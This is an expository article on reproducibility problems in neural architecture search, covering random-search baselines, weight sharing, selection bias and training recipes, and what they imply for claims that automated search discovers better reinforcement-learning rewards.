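# What neural architecture search's reproducibility problems teach about claims of automated reward discovery

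## How automated search works and how it can appear to succeed

Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automated design of neural networks. A network's architecture is the number of layers it has, the operation each layer performs, and which layers feed into which. Engineers long chose these by hand through trial and error, which in NAS is done by a program. The idea dates from the late 1980s, but it drew wide attention only in 2017, when Zoph and Le ran a search on 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks and got competitive results on two standard benchmarks. White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, count more than 1,000 new papers on the subject in two years.

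Around 2019, several groups found that many of the gains reported for neural architecture search shrank or vanished when compared with random choice using the same compute. Researchers now make similar claims about searching for other things, including reward functions, the signals that reinforcement learning agents learn to maximise. Whether those claims will have the same problem depends on how the search works, and the basic method is the same in both fields.

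### The parts of a search

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2019) describes NAS methods in terms of three components: a search space, a search strategy, and a way of evaluating candidates.

The search space is the set of architectures that the search may return. In a simple one, every candidate is a chain of layers, and the open choices are the number of layers, the operation at each, and settings such as filter size. More often, the program designs only a small block, called a cell, and stacks copies of it in a fixed pattern. Common spaces range from a few thousand architectures to more than 10^20. People build much of what they already know into these spaces. White and colleagues point out that most of the popular ones borrow heavily from the best hand-made networks for the task. Most of the networks in such a space may therefore be good before the search starts.

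The search method is the rule for choosing which candidates to try next. An evolutionary method keeps a population of networks, makes small changes to some of them, and drops others. A reinforcement learning method trains a second network to propose architectures. A gradient-based method blends the possible operations at each position, adjusts the blend, and keeps one operation for each position at the end.

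Evaluation means scoring a candidate. The simplest way is to train the network on one set of data and measure its accuracy on another, the validation set. This is slow, so researchers have put much of their effort into shortcuts, such as sharing weights among similar candidates so that each doesn't have to be trained from scratch.

White and colleagues combine all this in one definition. Given a search space, a dataset, a training recipe (the settings for training a candidate, such as the number of passes over the data) and a budget of time or compute, the goal is to find, within the budget, the architecture with the highest validation accuracy when trained on that dataset with that recipe. In symbols, the search looks for the architecture a that minimises the validation loss L_val(w*(a), a), where w*(a) stands for the weights that minimise the training loss of a. One optimisation is nested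 inside another, so every step of the outer search requires a round of training. The recipe and the budget are part of the problem, so two results are not comparable if one network was trained for longer or came from a search with ten times the budget.

### Rewards as something to search for

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a number after every step, and learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the total of those numbers as large as it can. The numbers come from the reward function, which standard theory takes as given. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) treated the reward function as something to search for. This required them to distinguish the reward, which the agent learns to maximise, from the fitness, an outside measure of the agent's resulting behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*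 (2026) begins its history of the field with that distinction.

Rewarding an agent only for fitness can produce less fitness than a different reward would, as one experiment by Singh and colleagues shows. A simulated animal lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one on every time step when it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal cannot eat. The experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions, each a different assignment of numbers to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn under each of them for lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The obvious reward, a positive number for being fed and zero for everything else, did very poorly. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry only, so a hungry agent was better off after drinking. The size of the difference between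 the two penalties mattered. Some rewards kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but those agents did not eat often enough.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the idea as an equation, and later work trimmed it into what the field calls the reward design problem. There is a world model M, which lists the possible states and actions and how actions change states, but contains no reward. There is a learning algorithm A, which takes a reward R and returns the policy A(R) that it learned in M under that reward. And there is a fitness function F, which scores policies. The problem is to find

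R* = the R that maximises F(A(R)).

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave the task to a language model in this same form. The form closely matches NAS, with the set of permitted reward functions as the search space, F(A(R)) as the evaluation, and whatever picks the next R as the search method. Singh and colleagues deliberately left the search method open, and in their own experiments they tried every reward on a coarse grid. Others have since used evolution over small reward programs, gradient methods, and, more recently, language models that write rewards as code.

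The A in the middle of the formula is what makes all this expensive. No formula gives F(A(R)) from the text of R, so testing a reward means training an agent on it from start to finish and watching what the agent does. On a small grid a researcher can afford thousands of such tests. In robotics, according to Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, one test takes hours and a full search takes hundreds of hours, so much more than anything else in the loop that they measure the cost of a search by the number of candidates it tests. (A full account of the search budget would add model calls and human tuning.)

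### Random sampling and random search

*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) recommends two baselines for judging how much the search method contributed to a candidate's high score. The two are easy to confuse.

Random sampling draws one candidate from the search space and returns it untested. This takes almost no compute, and the candidate's expected score is the average over the whole space. Random search draws many candidates, tests each one, and keeps the best. When a search method is compared with these baselines, random search should run for as long as that method does, and both baselines should use its procedure for testing candidates.

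If an elaborate search returns something no better than a random sample, a high score comes from the space and the training recipe. Beating random sampling shows that the candidates differ in quality and that the process picked one better than average. This is little evidence for the search method, since nearly any procedure that tests candidates and keeps the best can do it. Beating random search on the same budget is better evidence, because random search also tests candidates and keeps the best, and lacks only a rule for using past scores to choose the next one.

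Sophisticated search methods can beat random search by only a small margin. Elsken and colleagues describe one case study on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, in which evolution and reinforcement learning both reached about 3.5% error and random search reached about 4%. The two methods consistently did better, but a reader who saw only the 3.5% would credit them with far more than the half percentage point they added.

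Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, had proposed random search as the natural yardstick for adaptive methods years before, and simple probability explains why it does so well. Let p be the fraction of the space that counts as good. One uniform draw misses the good part with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one draw is good is therefore

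1 − (1 − p)^k.

The probability that at least one of 60 independent random draws lands in the top 5% of a search space is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95.4%. This doesn't depend on the size of the space, so 60 draws are as likely to include a top-5% architecture in a space of 10^18 as in one of ten thousand.

The formula has two limits. A candidate in the top 5% is only as good as the search space allows, and if only one candidate in a thousand is worth having, the same 95% chance takes about 3,000 draws. At several hours a draw, many laboratories can train 60 agents but most cannot train 3,000, so an intelligent search method has most to offer where good rewards are rare. The formula also gives only the chance that a good candidate is among the draws, and researchers still have to identify it from noisy scores.

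### The best of many noisy scores

Two training runs of the same candidate rarely give the same score, because each run involves random choices, such as a network's starting weights or an agent's exploratory moves. A number called the seed fixes these choices. A single noisy score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of many tends to be too high, because a candidate is more likely to come top if its score benefited from chance.

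To see the size of this effect, suppose all the candidates are equally good, and each measured score equals their common true value plus independent normal noise with standard deviation s. The best of k scores then exceeds the true value, on average, by s times a constant that depends only on k. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists exact values of the constant for small k and gives a close approximation for larger k. The table applies these values to rewards that all produce a true success rate of 50%, with s equal to 5 percentage points.

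| Candidates tested | Expected excess of the best score | Expected best score | Expected score of the winner on a fresh seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.42s | 57.1% | 50% |
| 16 | 1.77s | 58.8% | 50% |
| 80 | 2.43s | 62.1% | 50% |
| 400 | 2.97s | 64.8% | 50% |

A team that tested 400 of these rewards and published the top score would report a gain of nearly fifteen points when there was none. This overstatement is called selection bias, the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. The team's progress chart would also appear to show improvement, because the best score so far can never fall.

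The last column of the table shows the remedy, which is to retrain the winner on a new seed. The winner's search score is its true quality plus luck. The search chose this candidate partly for its luck, so that luck averages above zero. The luck in the new run played no part in the choice, so it averages zero, and the expected new score is the true quality. This works for any number of candidates and any amount of noise, provided that the team fixes its choice before the retest and reports only the new score, not an average of the two. Retesting several finalists and keeping the best brings back some of the bias. With three equally good finalists, the top retest score exceeds the true quality by 0.85 times the retest's standard deviation, on average. Using more seeds per candidate reduces this noise, since the mean over n seeds has standard deviation s/√n.

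*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) did such a retest on searched rewards. The search was run once with random search and once with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that keeps adjusting the distribution from which it draws. Each candidate was scored on three seeds per training task, and the top score was 0.707 for CMA-ES and 0.610 for random search. The experimenters then retested three finalists from each method on ten fresh seeds per task. All three from CMA-ES fell by between 0.096 and 0.179, to 0.611 or lower. All three from random search rose, two of them to 0.619 and 0.626. CMA-ES therefore lost its lead of nearly 0.1, and the ranking of the two methods reversed. Selection bias cannot explain the whole change, because it does not account for the rise in the random-search finalists' scores. The paper treats selection bias as an exploratory explanation and offers the different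 sets of seeds as an alternative.

Real candidates differ in quality, which changes the calculation. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies systems that keep a proposed change when its measured score improves, gives the general formula. Let h² be the share of the variation among measured scores that reflects true differences. The winner's score then overstates its true quality by (1 − h²) times the standard deviation of the measured scores times the same constant as before. When h² is zero, the formula gives the values in the table above. If true quality varies as much as the noise does, h² is one half. The best of 80 candidates will then measure about 3.4s above average, but only half of that advantage, about 1.7s, is real.

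A search can appear to succeed even when it tests only one candidate. The same paper works out the case of a single proposed change that does harm of size e, measured with noise whose standard deviation is also e. About one time in six, the noise makes the change look like an improvement, and a system that accepts whatever looks better will accept it. In those cases the measured effect is too high by about 1.53e on average, so the harmful change is recorded as a gain about half the size of the harm it does.

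The size of this bias depends on the noise and on how close the candidates are. In the simulations of *Valuing Winners* (2026), it was largest with small samples, heavy noise and near-ties, and already small when one option was clearly ahead. The table may also overestimate the bias in some fields. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured it in automated machine learning on 58 classification datasets. For each dataset, it took the best test score among the first k candidates and subtracted the test score of the candidate that separate validation data would have picked. The average difference was 0.11 percentage points of accuracy at 2 candidates and 0.27 at 80. A standard bound that assumes independent noise gave 1.30, about five times the difference measured at 80 candidates. The bound is somewhat loose anyway, but it was too high mainly because all the candidates were scored on the same test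 examples, and an unlucky set of examples lowers all the scores together without affecting which candidate wins.

Reward searches probably get less of this relief, because every candidate reward needs its own training run and much of the luck is in that run. Fresh seeds also correct only for the luck of the run. A reward that won because it happened to suit the search tasks will still suit them under any seed. Only a held-out test, on tasks used neither in the search nor in choosing the winner, will reveal this.

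A large search is not suspect merely because it is large. Singh and colleagues picked their winner from 3,240 rewards, so many that one could easily have won by luck. But they averaged fitness over many sampled environments, and every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst, with performance peaking at one size of penalty. If luck had produced these results, the winning rewards would have been scattered across the search space.

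### Three claims that are easy to run together

When researchers announce that a search has discovered a better reward, they may mean that this reward is better than the alternatives (a claim about the found object). They may mean that their method finds better rewards than simpler methods do on the same budget (a claim about the search). Or they may mean that the reward captures what people wanted from the agent, as well as raising the score used to select it (a claim about intent).

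In this invented example, the claim about the found object is true and the other two are false. A team wants a robot arm to clear tables in a café, and its fitness function counts the plates removed in ten minutes. An evolutionary search tests 80 rewards. The team retests the winner on twenty fresh seeds, and the arm removes 30 plates on average, against 22 under a reward that an engineer wrote, with the same learning algorithm and training time. The found reward is therefore better by the team's measure. Then a colleague draws 80 rewards at random from the same space, tests them in the same way, and retests her best one, which also averages 30 plates. The evolutionary method added nothing, because the space was full of rewards that scored well. When someone watches the arm, they see it sweeping plates onto the floor, including plates that people are still eating from, so its higher score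 doesn't mean it is clearing tables as the team wanted.

Neither fresh seeds nor a fairer baseline would have exposed the broken plates, because the fault was in the fitness function, the only measure the search used. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), on rewards for a racing game, assumes for a similar reason that no fitness function is available during the search. Writing one can be as hard as writing the reward, since success is often too vague or too complex to put into numbers. A reward search with a hand-written fitness function F moves that difficulty from the reward R to F, where it is easier to overlook.

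## Random search given equal compute: the 2019 test of ENAS and DARTS

Early architecture searches trained every candidate from scratch, which took a great deal of computation. To reach the best results of the time on CIFAR-10, one group used 2,000 GPU days on reinforcement learning and another used 3,150 on evolution. (A GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day.) Two later methods needed far less. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, which finished a search on a single GPU in under 16 hours. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) introduced a method of the same name that took between one and four GPU days. On CIFAR-10, the ENAS network had 2.89% error and the DARTS network 2.76%, close to the 2.65% of the network found by the 2,000-GPU-day search.

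Both groups also searched for networks that predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. These networks are scored by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely candidates left for the next word, so lower is better. In 2019, two other groups tested how much of these results came from the search methods by comparing those methods with random choice.

### How weight sharing works

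A conventional search trains each candidate for hours, records one score and throws the trained weights away. ENAS instead shares a single set of weights among all candidates, around 10^15 of them in the text search space. The weights belong to one large graph that contains every connection the search space allows, with a separate weight matrix for each connection. A candidate architecture is a selection of these connections, so two candidates that both feed node 2 into node 3 use the same matrix there.

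The search alternates between two phases. In the first, a separate network called the controller draws an architecture for each small batch of training data, and the training step adjusts only the weights that this architecture uses. In the second, the weights stay fixed while the controller draws more architectures. Each gets a quick score on some validation data, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring choices more likely. At the end, the controller draws several architectures, and the one that scores best with the shared weights is then trained from scratch.

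DARTS has no controller. At each connection it runs all the candidate operations at once and takes a weighted average of their outputs, in which operation o has the weight

exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α_o′),

where the sum runs over all the operations on offer and the α's are adjustable numbers. The output changes smoothly with the α's, so gradient descent can adjust them to lower the validation loss, while alternate steps adjust the shared weights w to lower the training loss. Instead of retraining the weights fully after every change to the α's, DARTS uses the weights after a single further training step as a stand-in. When the search ends, the strongest operations stay and the rest go. The outcome depends on the seed, especially on text, so Liu and colleagues ran the search four times, trained the four resulting cells briefly and kept the best.

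Both methods assume that a candidate that scores well with shared weights will also do well when trained on its own. This isn't obvious, since two architectures may work best with quite different values in the same weight matrix. Pham and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty but were encouraged by earlier work in which weights learned for one task had worked for another.

### The random baselines in the original papers

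Pham and colleagues tested whether their results came from the search or from the search space by drawing one random architecture from each space and training it with the same settings as the ENAS network. The random text cell reached a perplexity of 81.2, against 55.8 for ENAS, and the random image cells had 6.77% error, against 3.54% for ENAS without an extra data-augmentation step. One draw from each space is weak evidence. Ten random text cells in the second 2019 study, trained with different code, averaged a perplexity of about 60 with a standard deviation of 0.65, so the 81.2 was probably due more to the training than to the cell.

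Liu and colleagues used a better random baseline. They drew 24 random architectures for images and 8 for text, trained each for four to six GPU hours, and gave the best one a full training run. The search took 4 GPU days on images and 2 on text, about as much as DARTS. But DARTS used shared weights to score candidates with little compute, so the two methods differed in both how they chose candidates and how they scored them. The chance of drawing at least one architecture from the top 1% of the space is about 8% with 8 random draws and 95% with 300.

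DARTS had a perplexity of 55.7 on text, compared with 59.4 for random search, and an error rate of 2.76% on images, compared with 3.29%. Liu and colleagues called this a significant improvement. They also described random search as competitive and took this as a sign of how much the design of the search space matters.

### Random search with cheaper scoring

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) kept DARTS's search spaces and most of its set-up, and gave random search two ways to score candidates using less compute.

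One was early stopping, using an algorithm called ASHA. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) introduced ASHA for tuning the settings of machine-learning models. It builds on a simpler procedure called successive halving. Starting with nine random candidates, successive halving might train each for one unit of time and keep the best three, train those for three units each and keep the best one, then train that one for nine. Each round takes nine units, 27 in all, whereas training all nine candidates for nine units each would take 81. But machines sit idle until the slowest candidate in a round has finished. ASHA removes the wait by promoting a candidate as soon as it ranks high enough among those that have finished the round so far. If none qualifies, it starts a new random one. As a result, it promotes some candidates too early, roughly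 √n of the first n.

Li and Talwalkar first trained each architecture for one epoch (one pass through the training data), then gave the top quarter of each round four times as much training, up to 300 epochs. Training took an average of 9 minutes per architecture for text and 19 for images. This is still random search, because the scores affect only how long a candidate trains, not which candidate comes next.

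The other version used weight sharing without a controller. It trained the shared weights on random architectures, one per batch of data, then used them to score thousands of new random architectures and kept the best. Li and Talwalkar ran this four times, trained the four winners for longer and chose among them, as Liu and colleagues had done. This version is especially informative because DARTS also shares weights, so the main difference left between them is the search method.

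In the table, ENAS's published compute figures cover only the search. The image-classification errors are averages over ten training seeds, except those for ENAS, which are single values.

| Method | Text: GPU days | Text: test perplexity | Images: GPU days | Images: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS, published | 0.5 | 56.3 | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| ENAS, repeated by Liu and colleagues | 0.5 | 58.6 | 6 | 2.91% |
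| Random search by Liu and colleagues | 2 | 59.4 | 4 | 3.29% |
| DARTS, published | 2 | 55.7 | 5 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2 | 55.9 | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search with early stopping | 2 | 56.4 | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 1.25 | 55.5 | 9.7 | 2.85% |

On language modeling, random search with early stopping evaluated more than 300 architectures in the two GPU days that DARTS used, and reached a perplexity of 56.4. That is about the same as the published ENAS result, which is itself uncertain. A workshop version, *Faster Discovery of Neural Architectures by Searching for Paths*, reports 57.8, the preprint reports 55.8, and the conference paper, *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameters Sharing* (2018), reports 56.3. Li and Talwalkar trained the published cell with the published code and could not reproduce 56.3. Liu and colleagues had obtained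 63.1 with ENAS's code and 58.6 with their own. Changing the training code therefore moved this cell's score by 4.5 points, more than the gap between DARTS and the old random baseline. A hand-designed network with a more elaborate output layer scored 54.4, better than anything in the table, although that layer would probably have helped the searched cells too.

For images, Li and Talwalkar set the 2.85% error of early-stopped random search against ENAS's 2.89%. But 2.85% is the best of ten training seeds. The mean was 3.03% with a standard deviation of 0.13, and the best of ten such runs should come out near 2.83% by luck alone. Whether random search matched ENAS on images is therefore unclear, because ENAS's figure comes with no average or spread. (The random network was also less than half the size, with 2.2 million weights against 4.6 million.)

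DARTS stayed ahead of early-stopped random search on both benchmarks, so the 2019 test did not show that its search method was worthless. But its lead shrank from 3.7 points of perplexity to 0.5 on text, and from 0.53 percentage points to 0.25 on images. The image networks probably differ in quality, since each average covers ten training seeds. The half-point gap on text is harder to interpret because results varied so much from one search to the next.

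### Variation between runs

Random search with shared weights reached a perplexity of 55.5 on text, better than every earlier automated method. Li and Talwalkar then repeated the entire procedure with new seeds and got 56.5, slightly worse than random search with early stopping. On images, they ran the procedure six times, and the average error for each run ranged from 2.85% to 3.00%, with an overall mean of 2.92%. All six runs did better than random search with early stopping, but none did better than DARTS.

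They had also tuned this method, starting from DARTS's settings and changing a few at a time until the results were competitive. On images, four trials with the first settings averaged 3.45% error and four with the final settings averaged 3.03%, while DARTS averaged 2.94% in the same test. They chose the winning image network by its test error, so its 2.85% probably understates its true error slightly. The GPU days in the table exclude this tuning, though it belongs in the search budget. It is unknown how much tuning had gone into DARTS's own settings. Early stopping is the cleaner baseline because it ran on its default settings.

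Results varied widely between trials of the same method. In the published DARTS experiment on text, the four cells had validation perplexities between 63.4 and 67.3 after 300 epochs. In the rerun they fell between 64.0 and 67.7, and in the two final runs of random search with shared weights between 63.8 and 66.7. The averages of these sets of four ranged only from 64.7 to 66.0, so the methods differed less from one another than the trials of any one method did. Keeping only the best of four trials hides this variation and favours a method whose results vary more. For example, with DARTS's own settings, random search with shared weights averaged 65.9 and DARTS averaged 66.0, but the best random search trial was 65.6 and the best DARTS trial was 64.0.

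A further difficulty is that the order of the finalists depended on how long they trained. Li and Talwalkar followed four text cells from 300 to 3,600 epochs:

| Source of the cell | Validation perplexity, 300 epochs | Validation perplexity, 3,600 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, first run | 63.8 | 57.8 |
| Early stopping | 63.9 | 58.6 |
| Shared weights, second run | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| DARTS | 64.0 | 58.2 |

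At 300 epochs the cells were almost tied, and the DARTS cell was last. By 3,600 epochs it was second, and the gap between best and worst had grown from 0.2 to 1.0. The image results were more troubling, because the best of the four networks from the DARTS rerun after 100 epochs was the worst after 600, and Liu and colleagues had made their choice at 100. Li and Talwalkar chose after 600, which is why their rerun took 10 GPU days. Reward searches that shorten agents' training to save time are open to the same error, since the reward that produces the fastest early progress may not produce the best final behaviour.

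### Exact and broad reproducibility

Li and Talwalkar distinguish two kinds of reproducibility. A result is exactly reproducible if someone else can obtain the reported number, and broadly reproducible if they can obtain a similar number when the seeds and other incidental conditions change. Exact reproduction requires the search code, the code for training and testing the final architecture, a record of any tuning done on that architecture, and the seeds. Testing broad reproducibility requires only the first three.

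They checked 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at leading machine-learning conferences since 2018. None was exactly reproducible.

| Methods | Search code | Training and testing code | Record of tuning | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS, DARTS | yes | yes | missing | no |
| NAO | yes | yes | grid search | no |
| SMASH, NASBOT, path-level transformation | yes | yes | no tuning known | no |
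| ProxylessNAS | no | yes | no tuning known | no |
| Hierarchical evolution, one-shot search, graph hypernetworks, SNAS, learnable embeddings | no | no | – | – |

Five of the papers had no code, and the seven with some code had no random seeds. Seeds would not always have been enough to reproduce a result, because DARTS's image code could give different results with the same seed.

A result can be reproducible in one sense and not the other. DARTS was not exactly reproducible but did well on broad reproducibility, with 55.9 against a published 55.7 on text and 2.78% against 2.76% on images. Random search with shared weights was exactly reproducible on text, where anyone with the code and seeds can obtain 55.5, but new seeds gave 56.5. ENAS's text result was reproducible in neither sense, while its image result held up when Liu and colleagues repeated the search with eight times the published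 compute. Li and Talwalkar's early-stopping result is not exactly reproducible either, since ASHA's decisions depend on which machine finishes first. Broad reproducibility matters more for a claim of discovery, because rerunning a fixed seed reproduces a lucky result as well as a typical one. It is also expensive to establish, and the experiments in this one paper took several months and tens of thousands of dollars.

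### Ten searches against ten random draws

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, compared the search methods with a weaker baseline. They ran each method with ten seeds and trained the architecture each run returned. For the baseline, they drew ten architectures at random, one per seed, and trained them for just as long. They call this random search, but it is random sampling because they did not test candidates before choosing.

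On text, the random cells had an average validation perplexity of 60.13. ENAS averaged 59.88, DARTS 60.61, and NAO, which learns to predict the scores of untested architectures, 61.99. Only NAO's difference from random was statistically clear, and NAO was worse. On images, the random networks averaged 96.44% accuracy, DARTS 96.62%, ENAS 96.79% and NAO 96.86%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods perform about as well as random choice. This conclusion is slightly too strong for images, because the leads of ENAS and NAO, though under half a percentage point, are unlikely to be due to chance (p-values of 0.01 or less). The test also puts DARTS at a disadvantage, because Liu and colleagues meant people to run it four times and keep the best result.

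When a search method only ties with random sampling, either nearly every architecture in the space is good, or better ones exist and the method misses them. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) raises the first possibility about the strong results of random search, which came from spaces already known to contain good architectures. To distinguish the two explanations, Yu and colleagues used spaces small enough for them to know the true quality of every candidate. One space had 32 text cells, and training each of them ten times took about 5,000 GPU hours. None of the three methods returned the best cell, and in ten runs DARTS never returned one of the top five.

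The other was an existing collection of 423,624 image networks with recorded accuracies. The three methods mostly missed the better networks in it. The best has 95.06% accuracy, and the best that any of the methods found in ten runs had 93.33%. ENAS's best network ranked about 97,000th. Since 23% of the networks are better than that, the chance that ten random draws would all be worse is 0.77^10, or about 7%. The same chance is 24% for DARTS's best network and 62% for NAO's.

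Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to weight sharing. They ranked architectures by their scores with shared weights and by their scores after separate training, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 for unrelated ones. Over ten runs, tau averaged −0.004 on text and 0.195 on images. A tau of 0.195 means that the two rankings agreed on the order of about 60% of architecture pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

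They then let ENAS and NAO search the image collection using the true accuracies. The chance of beating ten random draws rose from 7% to 90% for ENAS and from 62% to 92% for NAO. The rules for choosing candidates were therefore sound, at least in this space, but the scores they used were bad. Someone who looked only at the tie with random sampling might have discarded the rules instead of the scoring method.

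This seems to conflict with Li and Talwalkar's results, in which shared weights helped random search on images. A rough calculation suggests how both could be right. If scores followed a normal distribution, a tau of 0.195 would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.3. The top scorer among 5,000 random candidates would score about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, and its expected true quality would be about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. That is as good as picking the best of four or five candidates when their true quality is known. A poor score can still be useful if it takes little enough compute to apply thousands of times. It would add nothing with a tau near zero, as on text, where one of the two runs with shared weights did better than early stopping and the other did worse.

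Later work also found that the effect varies between search spaces. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search*, describe an "optimization gap", meaning that training can make the large shared network very good without making the architectures inside it good. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) found that shared weights overrate certain kinds of architecture. In one space they overrated networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers. Those networks were better on average, so the search was efficient. In another space the overrated architectures were poor on the whole, and early in the search the guidance from shared weights was worse than random search.

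## Average architectures, training recipes and seeds: the test of eight search methods

Yu and colleagues had found that ENAS, DARTS and NAO did little better than random sampling. In *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) ran a similar test on eight methods and five image datasets, then investigated why the differences were so small. They chose methods whose code they could obtain and whose search took less than four GPU days on CIFAR-10. The eight were ENAS, DARTS and NAO; four close relatives of DARTS (PDARTS, StacNAS, MANAS and CNAS); and NSGANET, which uses a genetic algorithm.

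### Relative improvement over the average architecture

Each method comes with its own search space and training recipe, so its published accuracy does not show how much the search contributed. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each method with random architectures from its own space. For each method and dataset, they drew eight architectures at random, ran the search eight times with different seeds, and trained all sixteen architectures with the method's own recipe. They then calculated the relative improvement

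RI = 100 × (Acc_m − Acc_r) / Acc_r,

where Acc_m is the average test accuracy of the searched architectures and Acc_r that of the random ones. If the random architectures average 97.0% and the searched ones 97.5%, for example, the relative improvement is 0.52%. A good space or a good recipe raises both averages, so neither can produce a positive score on its own.

The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which is similar but has 100 classes instead of ten, and three smaller collections: Sport8 (1,579 pictures of eight sports), MIT67 (15,620 pictures of 67 kinds of indoor scene) and Flowers102 (8,189 pictures of 102 species). The table gives the relative improvement in percent and lists the methods in order of their CIFAR-10 scores.

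| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Sport8 | MIT67 | Flowers102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 0.74 | −0.89 | −1.06 | −0.66 | −2.48 |
| PDARTS | 0.52 | 1.20 | 0.51 | 1.19 | 0.20 |
| NAO | 0.44 | −0.01 | −2.05 | −1.53 | −0.13 |
| StacNAS | 0.43 | 2.87 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.16 |
| DARTS | 0.32 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| MANAS | 0.18 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 1.48 | 0.70 |
| ENAS | 0.01 | −3.44 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
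| NSGANET | −0.48 | 1.37 | 0.43 | 2.00 | 1.47 |

Thirteen of the 40 entries are negative. In each case, eight searches returned worse architectures, on average, than eight random draws. Only PDARTS beat the random average on all five datasets.

The methods did best on CIFAR-10, where seven of the eight scores are positive and the average is 0.27. On the other four datasets, the average is 0.10, 12 of the 32 scores are negative, and the scores are much more spread out, from −3.44 to 2.87. CNAS has the highest score on CIFAR-10 but falls below random on every other dataset.

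Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the methods' developers had tuned their settings on CIFAR-10. Yang's team kept those settings for the other datasets, apart from using smaller networks where there was less data. Retuning a method for the flowers dataset might improve its results there, but it would take time and compute, and none of the eight methods came with a record of how much its original tuning had taken. Yang and colleagues argue that a method should either work on new tasks without retuning or have the tuning counted in its search budget. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022), which covers 25 combinations of search space and dataset, also reports that many conclusions drawn from a few benchmarks do not hold on others.

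Sport8 leaves only about 316 pictures for testing, so DARTS's score of −0.13 there amounts to less than one picture per network. The formula also makes real progress look small when accuracy is already high. Going from 97.0% to 97.5% removes a sixth of the errors but is a relative improvement of only 0.52%. However, random sampling is a weak baseline, so a positive score is little evidence in a method's favour, while a negative one is a bad sign.

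### The effect of the training recipe

The average accuracy of random architectures differed more between methods than any method's result differed from its own random average. For example, CNAS had the largest gain of the eight on CIFAR-10, at 0.69 percentage points. Since that is a relative improvement of 0.74%, its random architectures must have averaged about 93%, and its searched ones about 94%. Random architectures from the DARTS space average 97% with DARTS's recipe, which trains them for 600 epochs instead of CNAS's 200. Someone who compared only final accuracies would conclude that DARTS had the better search method, although even its random architectures were more accurate than the ones CNAS found by searching.

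To measure the effect of the recipe, Yang and colleagues drew eight random architectures from the DARTS space and trained them on CIFAR-10 with ten different recipes. The plainest was 600 epochs of training with no extras. The fullest had 1,500 epochs, wider networks and four additional techniques:

- Cutout blanks out a square in each training image.
- DropPath switches off random connections during training.
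- An auxiliary tower adds a second output partway through the network, which gives the earlier layers a more direct training signal.
- AutoAugment distorts the training images in ways that an automated search has selected.

Accuracy differed by more than 3 percentage points between the plainest and fullest recipes, over four times the best search gain of 0.69. With the fullest recipe, the best of the eight random architectures reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result. This comparison slightly overstates the recipe's effect, because widening a network also changes its architecture. But ResNet-50, a hand-designed network, showed a similar pattern.

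A claim of reward discovery has the same problem if the agent with the new reward also trains longer, or uses a better-tuned learning algorithm, than the agent with the old one. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting results with and without such extras.

### A narrow search space

Yang and colleagues next trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space with DARTS's usual recipe. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23, and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. The space contains about 10^18 architectures, but nearly all of them seem to perform about equally well.

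If the searched architectures vary as much as the random ones, the difference between their averages, each over eight architectures, has a standard error of about 0.12 points. DARTS's lead of about 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 is therefore probably real, and ENAS's lead of 0.01 is indistinguishable from zero.

There was also little to gain. The best of the 214 random architectures was 0.53 points above the average, a relative improvement of 0.55%. PDARTS's relative improvement averaged 0.52% over eight searches. Its training recipe differs slightly from DARTS's, so the comparison is rough, but PDARTS seems to have found architectures about as good as the best random one. That is a respectable result for a search method, even though half a point looks like a failure in the table.

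The choice of operations mattered little. Yang and colleagues built a deliberately poor version of the search space, with plain, inefficient filters in place of the usual ones, and trained 56 random architectures from it. Accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. They concluded that most of the performance comes from the overall structure, which people designed and the search could not change.

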